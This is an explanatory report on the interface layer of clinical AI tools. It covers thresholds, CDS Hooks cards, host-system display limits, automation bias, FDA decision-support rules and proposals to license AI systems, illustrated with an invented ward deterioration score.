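# Interface requirements for clinical AI: what clinicians see, when they see it, how it is explained and how they override it

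## What the interface layer is and who controls it

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) tools take data about a patient, such as blood pressures, a scan or a recorded conversation, and return something meant to help with care, such as a risk estimate, a mark on an image or a draft note. Many of them count as clinical decision support (CDS), an older and broader term for software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. The model is the component that computes the result. Clinicians almost always use it through the interface layer, the software between the model's raw output and the clinician's action. This layer sets the thresholds, wording, placement, timing, explanation and controls for responding. Much of it sits inside a host system, the program in which the clinician already works, usually an electronic health record or an image viewer.

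*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 research papers and identified 15 kinds of information that these interfaces show health professionals, including predictions, explanations, published evidence and facts about the model's training data. A research team that builds its own interface can choose freely among them, but a company that sells a model to a hospital usually cannot, because the model's output passes through software that other companies wrote and hospital staff configured. Either group can shorten, restyle, delay or drop part of the output.

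### A ward score as the running example

The rest of this report uses one invented tool as its example, and the tool's figures are also invented. A company has trained a model to estimate how likely a patient on a general hospital ward is to deteriorate, based on vital signs, laboratory results and age. Deterioration here means an emergency transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or an unexpected death. The model runs on the company's own server and produces a new estimate between 0 and 1 whenever a nurse records new observations. Nurses and physicians see the result in a health record that a different company supplies. Of every 1,000 patients on these wards, 50 deteriorate.

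A nurse cannot act on a score of 0.34 without some rule for what counts as high. The usual rule is an alert threshold, the score above which the software notifies someone. Three measures describe the resulting alerts. Sensitivity is the share of the 50 deteriorating patients for whom the software raises an alert. Specificity is the share of the 950 stable patients for whom it raises none. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. Nurses notice PPV most because it determines how often they answer an alert and find that the patient is deteriorating.

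*Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* (Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather, 2025) points out that most research on medical AI concentrates on technical measures such as sensitivity and specificity. These measures depend on both the model and the threshold, so whoever can move the threshold can change them without changing the model (the arithmetic is under "Deciding when the output appears").

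Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated suggestion, and it can lead to wrong action or to inaction. For example, a physician may follow a wrong alert and start unnecessary treatment, or a nurse may see that a patient is pale and breathing fast but not call anyone because there is no alert.

### From raw score to recorded response

When a nurse on a surgical ward enters a patient's observations, a model that predicts deterioration might return 0.34. The model's developer has already decided which events count as deterioration, how far ahead the model predicts, and whether a reader can take 0.34 to mean that about 34 in 100 such patients deteriorate. The developer also chose what the model does when a blood result is missing.

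The next step is post-processing, the code that turns the number into a category. *DR-LabStack* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026) describes a small website where this step is unusually easy to inspect. The site uses four models that other researchers had trained to predict diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Its code compares each model's output with 0.5 and prints "High Risk of DR!" or "Low Risk of DR!". Two of the models return a continuous score. The other two already return 0 or 1, so the cut-off does not change their results, and Xu and colleagues warn that the common threshold does not put the four models on a shared probability scale. A patient who scores 0.51 gets the same message as one who scores 0.99, and the page shows neither score.

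The same code contains smaller choices. If an empty field gets past the form's checks, the browser sends a zero, which the model would treat as a measurement. The codes for gender and race still need checking against the ones in the training data. DR-LabStack is a research demonstration that no clinician has tested, so it is weak evidence about commercial products, but it shows how many clinical choices can end up in integration code that the model's builders never wrote. For the ward score, the company sets a default threshold, and the hospital's informatics team, the staff who configure clinical software, may change it. The company and the team need that arrangement in writing, because otherwise neither knows which sensitivity the ward is getting.

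Somebody then has to turn "0.34, above threshold" into a message with text, a level of urgency and a destination. This may be the model developer or an integration vendor, which sells ready-made connections between outside software and health records. Redox, one such vendor, says the most common events that trigger a message are opening a chart, creating or signing an order, and scheduling. The message then typically appears as a pop-up or in a separate frame. Redox's list does not include entering a set of observations, which is the moment that matters most for the ward score.

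When the message reaches the health record, control passes to the host-system vendor. Its programmers decide which events can call an outside service, which parts of the message appear on the screen, and what they look like there. In *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026) describe how the integration rules of large record vendors (they name Epic, Oracle Health, Meditech and athenahealth) affect tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. The rules shape what such a tool can display, how it can arrange the information and how clinicians can interact with it. The same product may therefore behave differently in two hospitals, and differences between two products may result as much from the record systems as from the products' own design. Biro and colleagues based their account on expert discussion and did not measure how large the differences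 are. Their affiliations include a company that sells these tools.

Within the host vendor's limits, the hospital's informatics team chooses which wards and roles get alerts, and whether an alert appears in a list, a side panel or a window that blocks the screen. Those limits can be tight. In athenahealth's *athenaOne CDS Hooks Integration Guide* (2024), the only switch for an outside service covers a whole medical practice, and control by user or department was still being planned. A hospital with only that switch could not send the ward score to nurses first and to physicians only if nobody responds.

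Finally, the nurse opens the chart, calls a physician, closes the alert, or carries on. The host vendor has decided which of these actions the record logs and which it reports to the company that built the model (see "Designing the override").

### What a CDS Hooks card can carry

HL7 (Health Level Seven), which publishes the main standards for exchanging health data, has one for this kind of traffic called *CDS Hooks*, currently at version 2.0.1. A hook is an event in the host system, such as a clinician opening a patient's chart or selecting an order. When the event occurs, the host sends the outside service a request with identifiers for the user and the patient. The host may also include some or all of the patient data that the service has asked for in advance, and leave the service to fetch the rest. HL7 wants the service to respond within about 500 milliseconds. The response contains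 one or more cards, which are short packages of text and proposed actions, or an empty list if there is nothing to report.

A card for the ward score might carry the summary "High deterioration risk (score 0.34). Reassess now.", the urgency label "warning", the company's name as the source, and a suggestion to order repeat observations in 30 minutes. HL7 defines these fields, but the host decides how they look and whether the card appears at all. The athenahealth guide, last revised in May 2025 when the product was in alpha testing, describes one vendor's choices.

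| Part of the message | What the sender supplies | What HL7 leaves to the host | What athenahealth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | One sentence under 140 characters | Whether and where to show it | Bold plain text on a card 256 pixels wide |
| Detail | Longer formatted text | May hide it behind a click on non-urgent cards | Puts it behind a "View details" link on every card |
| Indicator | "info", "warning" or "critical" | May use it for sorting or colour | Sorts by urgency; red bar for critical, orange for warning |
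| Source | Name, with optional link, icon and topic | May ignore or rescale the icon | Shows the name at bottom right; drops icon and topic |
| Suggestions | Proposed changes, with an optional "recommended" mark | May preselect or highlight the recommended one | Shows links or checkboxes; drops the mark |
| Links | A web page or an app | Whether to open it without a click | Web pages open in a new tab, apps inside the record |
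| System actions | Changes for the host to make without asking the user | Whether to apply them | Does not support them |

A card has no field for a probability, a confidence level or a PPV, so the table has no row for them. They can be sent only as text in the summary or the detail, or in an extension, a custom field that sender and host must agree on beforehand. In *docs / Issue #33 What Markdown flavor and/or restrictions*, an implementer who posts as robs16 (2017) described putting secondary statements, citations and supporting evidence in the detail field because there was no better place for them. athenahealth's screen shows that field only after a click, even on critical cards, for which HL7 does not offer hiding as an option. If a hospital wants nurses to see how often the ward score's alerts are right, that information has to fit into the 140-character summary or reach them another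 way.

The urgency label leaves room for judgement by both the sender and the host. HL7's *Change Log* shows that version 1.0 renamed the top value from "hard-stop", informatics jargon for an alert that blocks the user until he or she answers it, to "critical". The new label indicates only how serious the sender thinks the matter is, and the host decides whether to block the user. Senders' judgements also vary. EBMEDS, a decision-support service, gives a sample card that proposes a change of drug for a patient whose kidneys work so poorly that a thiazide, a common diuretic, loses its effect. The card has the lowest label, "info". For cards about insurance coverage, an earlier version of HL7's *Cards Profiles* stated that the label should reflect the clinician's point of view and not the payer's.

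Several services can respond to the same event, so these judgements can appear together on one screen. HL7 leaves services and hosts to decide how to rank the results and handle overlap. EBMEDS also relies on the host to remove duplicate suggestions. The ward score's "warning" may therefore appear below a "critical" message about something less urgent, even if every vendor has followed the standard.

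Timing is a more basic problem for the ward score. Under CDS Hooks, the host starts every exchange in response to something a user is doing. If a late laboratory result pushes the score across the threshold while nobody has the chart open, the company's server cannot use the standard to alert a nurse. HL7 lets anyone define new hooks, but a hook works only if the host supports it. athenahealth supports one hook, which fires when a clinician creates an order. In a ward record built the same way, the deterioration warning would wait until somebody next ordered a test or a drug. An informatics team with such a record would need a second channel, such as a column on the host's own patient list or a message to the nurse's phone, and each channel has its own wording and its own rules about who receives the warning.

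A nurse who sees no card on athenahealth's screen also cannot tell a low score from a failed connection or a closed panel. Cards appear in a side panel that opens automatically when they first arrive, but not after a user has opened or closed it by hand. The system discards any answer that takes longer than 10 seconds and shows an error message only if the panel is already open. This makes inaction from automation bias likely, because the nurse can take the absence of an alert as reassurance even when it doesn't reflect a low score.

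One vendor's alpha product cannot represent all hosts, and athenahealth reserved the right to change it. But the features missing from athenahealth's screen, which are system actions, the "recommended" mark and the topic field, all came in with version 2.0 of the standard, so a field's presence in the specification doesn't guarantee that hosts support it. HL7 has prepared a version 3.0, and its *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026) include a request to publish it while the second trial version still counts as current. The changes HL7 lists include a recommendation that host vendors describe in plain language what their CDS Hooks software can do. Anyone specifying a tool like the ward score can ask for that description now, field by field, and test it with a sample card before the screen design is signed off.

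### Linked apps, and who checks them

A developer who needs more room than a card provides can include a link to an app. Under a companion standard called SMART, the host opens the developer's web page and passes it the identity of the patient and the user. The developer controls everything on that page, such as a chart of the last 24 hours of scores, the observations that raised the score, and the PPV on this ward. The host still controls where the link appears and whether it works, and the clinician usually has to click it to open the app. HL7 lets the service request that the app open automatically. The host may then never show the card, so HL7 makes the service responsible for repeating any advice inside the app.

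HL7 makes the host vendor and the hospital each responsible for judging the suitability, safety and integrity of the outside services they use before any of this runs. Each should also keep a list of the services it has vetted. Epic, one of the record vendors that Biro and colleagues name, asks app developers to follow certain practices, such as retaining the patient's identity for the whole session when an app opens inside that patient's chart. But Epic says it does not endorse, certify or verify the safety or performance of the developers on its platform or of their software. Before an app can connect, a hospital employee with a specific permission has to download its registration.

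So vetting an app on Epic falls largely to the hospital, which wrote neither the model nor the record software. The hospital has some leverage through the service agreement, in which HL7 expects the parties to settle which hooks will trigger the service and which patient data it will receive. The hospital could also use the agreement to specify what HL7 leaves open, such as who may change the threshold and what the screen shows when the service fails.

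### Marks on a scan and generated text

Control over imaging tools is divided in the same way, though the technology is different. Hospitals store and exchange scans in a format called DICOM, and an AI tool that finds a suspicious spot on a chest X-ray sends its result back in that format for the radiologist's viewer to display. The developer can send the finding as structured data, such as coordinates, a measurement or a coded description. The viewer then draws the mark, and the radiologist can usually hide it, but the viewer's vendor decides its colour and thickness and whether the confidence value appears beside it. A viewer that cannot read that type of object may show nothing. The developer can instead send a copy of the scan with the mark already drawn into it. Almost any viewer can show this copy, and it looks exactly as the developer intended. But the radiologist cannot remove the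 mark from the copy and has to go back to the original image to see what lies underneath.

This tool also applies a threshold, marking only spots that score above some level. The radiologist can check a mark by looking at the spot on the same screen, whereas a nurse who reads "score 0.34" on the ward has to look elsewhere in the record, or go to the bedside, to check it.

Tools that generate text have no alert threshold. A note-writing tool drafts a note after every visit, and the clinician edits and signs it. What the draft contains depends instead on the choice of language model and its version, the speech recognition that feeds it, and the vendor's standing instructions to the model about what to include. Vendors update these often, so a hospital's notes can change even though nobody there changed a setting. For this reason, Biro and colleagues call for tracking versions and testing again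 after deployment.

Errors in such drafts are also harder to trace than errors in a score. Biro and colleagues write that an inaccurate note may come from gaps in the training data, a screen that makes review difficult, or a microphone that picked up the consultation badly. They add that vendors can generally demonstrate their interface and explain its design, but few can supply systematic evidence of how clinicians find mistakes when using it. A signed note will read fluently whether or not the clinician caught the mistake, so a hospital can only learn how well review works by watching clinicians use the tool in its own record system.

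## What model validation, device clearance and licensing leave unchecked

A hospital considering the ward score will want to know whether anyone has approved it. The company may offer a study of the model's accuracy or a regulator's permission to sell the product. Some physicians and state legislators in the United States want to add a licence for AI systems, modelled on a clinician's. A hospital can also write requirements for the interface and test the finished screen against them, but usually has to organise this itself. The table compares these four checks.

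| Approval | What the examiner looks at | Who examines | When | What can change afterwards without a new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level validation | Whether the model's outputs match what happened to patients in a data set | The developer or outside researchers | Before sale, sometimes again at the hospital | Wording, placement, timing, explanation and response controls, and often the threshold |
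| Device clearance | The manufacturer's product and the evidence for its stated use | A regulator, in the US the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Before sale, and again for some changes to the product | How the host system displays the output, who receives it, local settings |
| AI licence (proposed) | Test results, a supervised pilot and a permitted range of tasks | A licensing board or a new federal office | Before wider use, then at renewal | The host's display and the hospital's configuration, unless the licence covers them |
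| Interface requirements | The finished screen, inside the host system, with its real users | The hospital, with the model company and the host vendor | Before launch and after each change | Nothing in principle; in practice, any update that nobody reports to the hospital |

### Why accuracy does not settle safety

Accuracy figures describe what the model gets right, but patients benefit only if somebody acts, and the interface affects how often that happens. Suppose two hospitals use the ward score, and at each it raises an alert for 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate. Validation would show a sensitivity of 80% at both. The first hospital uses a pop-up that ends with "Reassess now". Its nurses respond to 36 of the 40 alerts, but they have come to depend on the pop-up and notice only 2 of the 10 patients the score misses, so 38 patients get help in time. The second hospital shows the alerts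 as a coloured number in the patient list. Its nurses respond to only 24, but they still watch for deterioration themselves and notice 6 of the 10 missed patients, so 30 get help in time.

Those numbers are invented, but an experiment has produced a similar effect. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) kept the model the same and changed how its advice was worded. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 people without clinical training, for an online experiment between May and December 2021. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency. For each summary, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn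 violent. The experiment randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group had no AI advice, and the other four saw advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model. Adam and colleagues had trained one version to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to give advice regardless of race or religion. Two of those four groups read a prescriptive recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other two saw a descriptive flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag where the model would have recommended medical help.

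The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.54 means the odds of calling the police were 54% higher.

| What the clinicians saw | Clinicians | African-American men compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men whose religion the summary omitted | Police suggested by the model compared with not suggested |
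|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 102 | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | n/a |
| Unbiased model, recommendation | 87 | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
| Biased model, recommendation | 90 | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Unbiased model, flag | 80 | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Biased model, flag | 79 | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

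The clinicians showed no measurable bias without advice. They called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when the biased model gave recommendations, but not when it gave flags. Clinical training gave little protection, since non-experts who read the biased recommendations had similar ratios (1.55 and 1.72).

The last column is the strongest evidence that wording matters. Clinicians followed the biased model when it made recommendations (2.82) but not when it raised flags (0.87), and the confidence intervals are far apart. The intervals for African-American men overlap (1.06–2.25 and 0.76–1.65), so that comparison alone would be weak evidence.

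Clinicians also followed the unbiased model less closely when it used flags, with a ratio of 1.57 against 2.74. Softer wording that protects patients from a bad model may therefore also lead clinicians to follow less of a good model's advice. To choose the wording well, a hospital needs some idea of how often its model is wrong. Adam and colleagues were not certain why clinicians followed the unbiased flags and not the biased ones. They suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

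The setting was artificial, since participants read short texts with no patient present, and the choice between police and medical help is not strictly a medical one. The summaries also stated race and religion explicitly, and Adam and colleagues note that a name, voice or picture might have brought out biases that the text did not. GPT-2 is long out of date, but its age matters less here than in a study of accuracy because the experiment measured how people respond to wrong advice.

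*Owning Decisions*, a paper on who can be held to own a decision made with AI support, points out that systems that only describe, without recommending anything, can still favour some goals and values over others. If the ward score's card drops "Reassess now" and keeps "High deterioration risk", someone has still chosen the threshold for high risk.

### What surveys of cleared devices found

Radiology has the clearest record of what approved products show their users. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed the public summaries of AI products that the FDA had cleared to help interpret medical images. They found 140 clearances between January 2016 and October 2023, covering 104 products and 37 diseases or conditions. For each product, they recorded how clinicians were meant to use it, what form its prediction took and any explanation it offered.

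Triage products, which flag a suspicious scan so that a radiologist reads it sooner, made up 59% of the total. Detection products, which mark a suspicious spot on the image, made up another 19%. The rest gave a diagnostic score or category, combined detection with diagnosis, or, for one specific application, interpreted the image without a clinician. Yes-or-no outputs were by far the most common. Among products that gave more than a yes or no, numerical scores were about three times as common as categories such as low, medium and high.

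Most often, products gave no explanation, largely because triage products do not offer any. Those that did explain their output usually marked the location of the finding with a box or heatmap. Five products described the finding in words, five gave measurements, and one showed similar cases from its training data. McNamara and colleagues counted location as an explanation, which is a loose definition because a box shows where the model found something but not why it was suspicious.

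Output took different forms even among the 14 products for breast cancer. Some were triage products, which move a scan up the reading list. Others marked a spot on the scan, gave a score, or did both. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage products. McNamara and colleagues argue that even seemingly minor differences in output may lead to large differences in clinical results, but their database only describes the products and doesn't test that claim. It also stops in October 2023, so it doesn't cover the newest products.

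A trial that follows patients to an outcome would test the model, the interface and the staff together, but few cleared devices have had one. Lunde (2026, *PLOS Digital Health*) searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. He could link 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, twelve had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

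Lunde's search may have missed trials that researchers registered elsewhere or under another product name, so the true number may be higher than three. The other devices may also have been tested with users, because researchers can measure how radiologists perform with a tool without following the patients. But a hospital should not assume that a cleared product has improved patients' health anywhere, with any interface.

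### Licensing an AI system like a clinician

Licensing is a response to a different problem with clearance. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) argues that the FDA's approach suits narrow tools but works less well when one generative model can do many jobs. It proposes treating such a model somewhat like a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who works under supervision within a defined scope of practice.

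Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow, describes how licensing would work. The model would first pass technical tests for each competence, similar to a national board examination, and then go through a supervised pilot at an accredited "implementation center", similar to a residency. The licence would list the permitted functions, patient populations and degree of autonomy, and give guidance on how closely a clinician should supervise each function. Each year the developer would run updated tests and report measures of clinical performance. A digital licensing board could demand changes to the model, put it on probation or revoke the licence.

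Clinicians at the implementation centre have to see the output somehow, so the pilot would test an interface, but only the one used at that centre. Bressman and colleagues leave site-specific implementation to each hospital's AI governance committee, which would vet the local set-up, decide what the system may do there and monitor quality. *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, on the website of CHLPI, a Harvard health law centre, describes the licence as covering the developer's base model. Two hospitals could therefore use the same licensed model with different thresholds, wording and override buttons, without the board having seen either version.

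A second proposal, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in April 2026 by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, would evaluate AI closer to where care happens. It covers AI systems that do clinical work with little or no supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, plus any relevant specialty boards. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. It would receive a licence only after that stage, for a defined scope in that setting, renewable every year or two. A new federal office would certify such systems against a national standard.

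Bergman also criticised federal plans to review powerful models before release, arguing that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". He wants every health system to validate AI tools on its own patients, whatever the vendor has reported. His argument applies equally to examining the model alone. The clinic stage of his proposal could catch some interface problems, such as a handover message that the receiving clinician misreads, but only if the reviewers examined what the clinician saw as well as whether the AI's answer was right.

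In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the first proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) find the idea promising but its details unsettled. They think existing frameworks can adequately regulate many single-purpose tools, which would probably include the ward score. They expect that generative systems would still need some central regulation to assess specific harms before use. They also doubt that medical boards could readily develop the expertise, and call liability for errors a "thorny question".

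### The state bills and Utah's pilot

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislators last revised in August 2026, would create a new kind of licensed health care provider, a company that runs a clinical AI service. New licensees would normally spend at least two years on a provisional licence, during which the state could cap patient numbers or require physicians to confirm the AI's decisions. ALEC, which circulates model policies among state legislators, has posted a closely matching draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate.

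BillTrack50's *ID H0945* (2026) lists a House committee meeting on 27 March 2026 as the last recorded step for a related bill in Idaho. Iowa House lawmakers advanced a similar bill that month, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). The Iowa Independent Physician Group opposed it, and its lobbyist argued that professional boards already have regulations that evolve with medicine.

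The Cicero Institute's text includes predicting deterioration, which is what the ward score does, in its list of clinical functions. But a tool does not count as a clinical AI service merely because it advises a licensed professional who keeps authority over the decision. The definition also excludes software that only displays or routes information, so it would not cover a health record that only shows another company's score.

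Advisory AI for critical or time-sensitive conditions needs a licence only if its maker intends or presents it as a substitute for a clinician's independent judgement, or if people reasonably rely on it as one. Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* contains a similar test. Whether nurses rely on the ward score in that way depends partly on the interface. If a hospital replaces a number in a list with a pop-up reading "Reassess now" and tells its nurses that they need not review patients without a pop-up, the tool may need a licence even though the model hasn't changed, and the company that would need the licence might never hear of the change.

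Parts of the Cicero Institute's bill do apply to the interface. Its "Clean Interface" rule bans advertising in a clinical encounter. A licensee must disclose a financial tie when its system recommends an affiliated company. The licensee must also keep a snapshot of every version of its algorithm for two years, including weights, decision logic and the standing instructions to a language model, so that an auditor can replay a case. The snapshot might capture a threshold or a message that the licensee controls. It would not capture how the hospital's record system handled the message, and the rule exempts components that the licensee cannot access, such as another company's general-purpose language model.

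A licensing board could use powers like these to decide how much the AI may do before a person approves it, and to require reports of malfunctions. It would struggle to decide whether the explanation sits behind a click, whether the alert reaches a nurse or a physician, or how many steps it takes to reject a suggestion, because those choices belong to hosts and hospitals that do not hold the licence. A regulator could make these choices conditions of the licence, but under the Cicero Institute's text, any new rule that materially restricts what licensees may do, or makes market entry materially harder, needs approval from two-thirds of the advisory board and written findings that it is the least restrictive way to address a risk to patients.

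Utah has gone further in practice, although without a licence of this kind. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a pilot under regulatory relief, limited to routine renewals that follow guidelines. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The system may then prescribe alone, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. GovTech reported that the state would track refill times, adherence, patient satisfaction, safety, cost and workflow efficiency.

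A renewal that no clinician sees has no clinician interface, but the physician who checks the first 250 renewals works from a screen. If that screen shows a conclusion that the request is appropriate but omits the patient's other drugs, the physician can verify very little. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined the related question of whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

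Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a unit of approval that would fit these cases better than a base model. They classify each combination of task and action, within the workflow where it runs, on a five-level scale of autonomy. A ward score that only advises is at level two. If the card also carries a prepared order for repeat observations that the nurse can release with one click, it is at level three, where each case needs explicit and informed authorisation. If the host places the order without asking, within set limits, it is at level four. The model is the same at all three levels, but Liu and Liu would have the hospital's permissions and operating conditions written down for each. Their paper is a viewpoint, and they do not claim that the scheme makes delegated action safe.

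### Whether device review already covers the interface

Regulators already do some of this work, as the company behind the ward score could point out. Wekenborg and colleagues note that the frameworks for medical devices include a usability engineering standard, with established methods for measuring how people interact with a device. For imaging tools, the FDA also decides part of what the radiologist sees, because it ties a product's type to what appears on the screen, as McNamara and colleagues' categories show. A triage product may flag a scan but not mark a location on it, and a developer who adds a score to a marked spot moves the product into a different category.

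But the review concerns the manufacturer's product, and for triage products the core study that the FDA requires tests how the AI performs on its own. Even a thorough usability test would cover only the screen the manufacturer showed participants. If the company tested a card with its reasons visible, a nurse using athenahealth's panel would still have to click to see them. The tested screen and the one in use can differ without either company breaking a rule. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* lists model design, local integration and clinician use as possible sources of error, and suggests that responsibility may be spread among developers, institutions and clinicians. Ratwani, Classen and Longhurst (2024), in *The Compelling Need for Shared Responsibility of AI Oversight*, likewise call for developers and users to share the work of testing and certification.

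The way clinicians use a tool can drift even if the screen stays the same. McNamara and colleagues cite a letter in which the FDA reminded health care providers that triage software for blocked large arteries in the brain does not diagnose blockages and cannot rule them out. A radiologist who treats an unflagged scan as clear makes the same mistake as a nurse who is reassured by the absence of an alert.

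The reply to the company's objection is strongest when a product's output passes through someone else's software, as the ward score's does. It is weaker for a product that comes with its own complete viewer, or for a linked app whose pages the manufacturer controls, because the manufacturer designed most of what the user sees. The reply also relies on what hosts and hospitals can change, and doesn't show how often their changes harm patients. A buyer can check for such changes by asking the manufacturer for the exact screen it tested, including the wording, threshold, visible fields and longest delay, and comparing it with the screen in the hospital's own record.

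## Finding the rules that already apply to the interface

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom regulates the whole interface. Device law covers the company that sells the ward score, and US certification rules cover the vendor of the health record. The EU's AI Act and a safety standard in England also put duties on the hospital. Anyone specifying the screen has to collect the requirements from all of these rules.

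### When decision support is a device in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system, such as a heart monitor.
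2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

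The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued it on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from it should expect to defend its own reading of the statute.

The ward score does not qualify for the exemption. The FDA's examples of a device include software that checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings from a patient's record for signs of deterioration and alerts a professional. The FDA says this software fails all four criteria. It accepts that vital signs from separate encounters generally do not form a "pattern" by themselves, so the ward score's company could argue that its use of routine observations meets the first criterion. The score would still fail the fourth. The FDA does not think software for a critical, time-sensitive decision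 can meet that criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

How far ahead the model predicts matters more than how the prediction is displayed. Replacing the pop-up with a number in a list would not solve the company's problem, because the prediction would be just as urgent. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device that it will oversee. Changing the interface helps imaging tools even less, because software that analyses a scan fails the first criterion whatever its screen looks like.

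### How the screen can change a product's legal status

For less urgent tools, the fourth criterion makes legal status depend partly on the interface. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. It also recommends that they list the inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them and what quality they need. Finally, it recommends a plain-language description of how they built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies.

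Developers can put all of this either in the software or in its labelling, which includes documents that a nurse may never open. The FDA also recommends that the output give the relevant facts about the individual patient and point out what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. To avoid information overload, it wants developers to put the facts that matter most to the decision first and make further detail available. Developers may take a different approach if it still lets professionals review the basis for the software's recommendations, and in some cases they may need usability testing to check this.

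Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what the user can see. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank authorised treatments for one patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. Neither is for urgent use, and both identify their users and inputs. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports with a summary of each study's strength, picks out the studies that best match the patient, and shows warnings from the drug labels. The FDA treats it as exempt if it meets the other three criteria. The FDA treats the depression program as a device solely because it offers none of these things.

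A third example lists follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but the software does not adequately show which facts it takes from the record or which of them influenced the result. It also does not explain how the developer separated the training data from the validation data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity. The FDA therefore classes it as a device. The company could add all the missing information without retraining the model. Conversely, a redesign that removes information to tidy the screen could turn exempt software into a device.

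The host system complicates this. Suppose the company that makes the ward score also sells a tool that lists follow-up options for patients who will go home in a few days, and delivers the list as a CDS Hooks card. The options go in the summary, and the reasons and missing values go in the detail field. On athenahealth's panel, a physician would have to click to learn that the latest kidney test is missing. The FDA accepts some layering of this kind, but the missing test may well matter to the decision, so the company would be safer mentioning it in the summary. If a host dropped the detail field, the company would still intend the physician to review the basis for the options, but the physician could not. None of the FDA's examples covers a host that removes information.

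Under the third criterion, a list of options counts as a recommendation, even if the software ranks them, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not. The follow-up tool could therefore pass if it lists a kidney scan among several possibilities and fail if it tells the physician to order one. The FDA has softened this rule and does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists this among the points that the FDA clarified when it replaced its September 2022 guidance. Software that gives only one option still fails the third criterion, so it remains unregulated only under a policy that the FDA can change without Congress.

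The exemption gives companies a good reason to explain their software, but it also means that the FDA does not review the screen of an exempt product. Protection then depends on clinicians reading and understanding the explanation, and the FDA expects developers to test this only in some cases.

### What the FDA suggests for the interface of a device

Because the ward score is a device, the company that makes it has to satisfy the FDA about the whole product. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the agency asks manufacturers of AI devices to include a description of the user interface in their submissions. The description could include pictures or drawings of the screens, the expected sequence of user actions and device responses, sample outputs and a recorded demonstration. A hospital that wants to see the tested screen can ask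 the company for the same material.

In the draft, transparency covers design as well as disclosure. Important information has to be accessible and understandable to users. The labelling should explain that the device uses AI and describe the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. The FDA included an example of a model card (a short, structured summary of these facts) and suggested ways to test whether users understand what they see.

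The FDA issued the 2025 draft for comment, not for implementation. Companies should check its guidance database for a final version before designing a screen around the draft, and hospitals should check before citing the draft in a contract.

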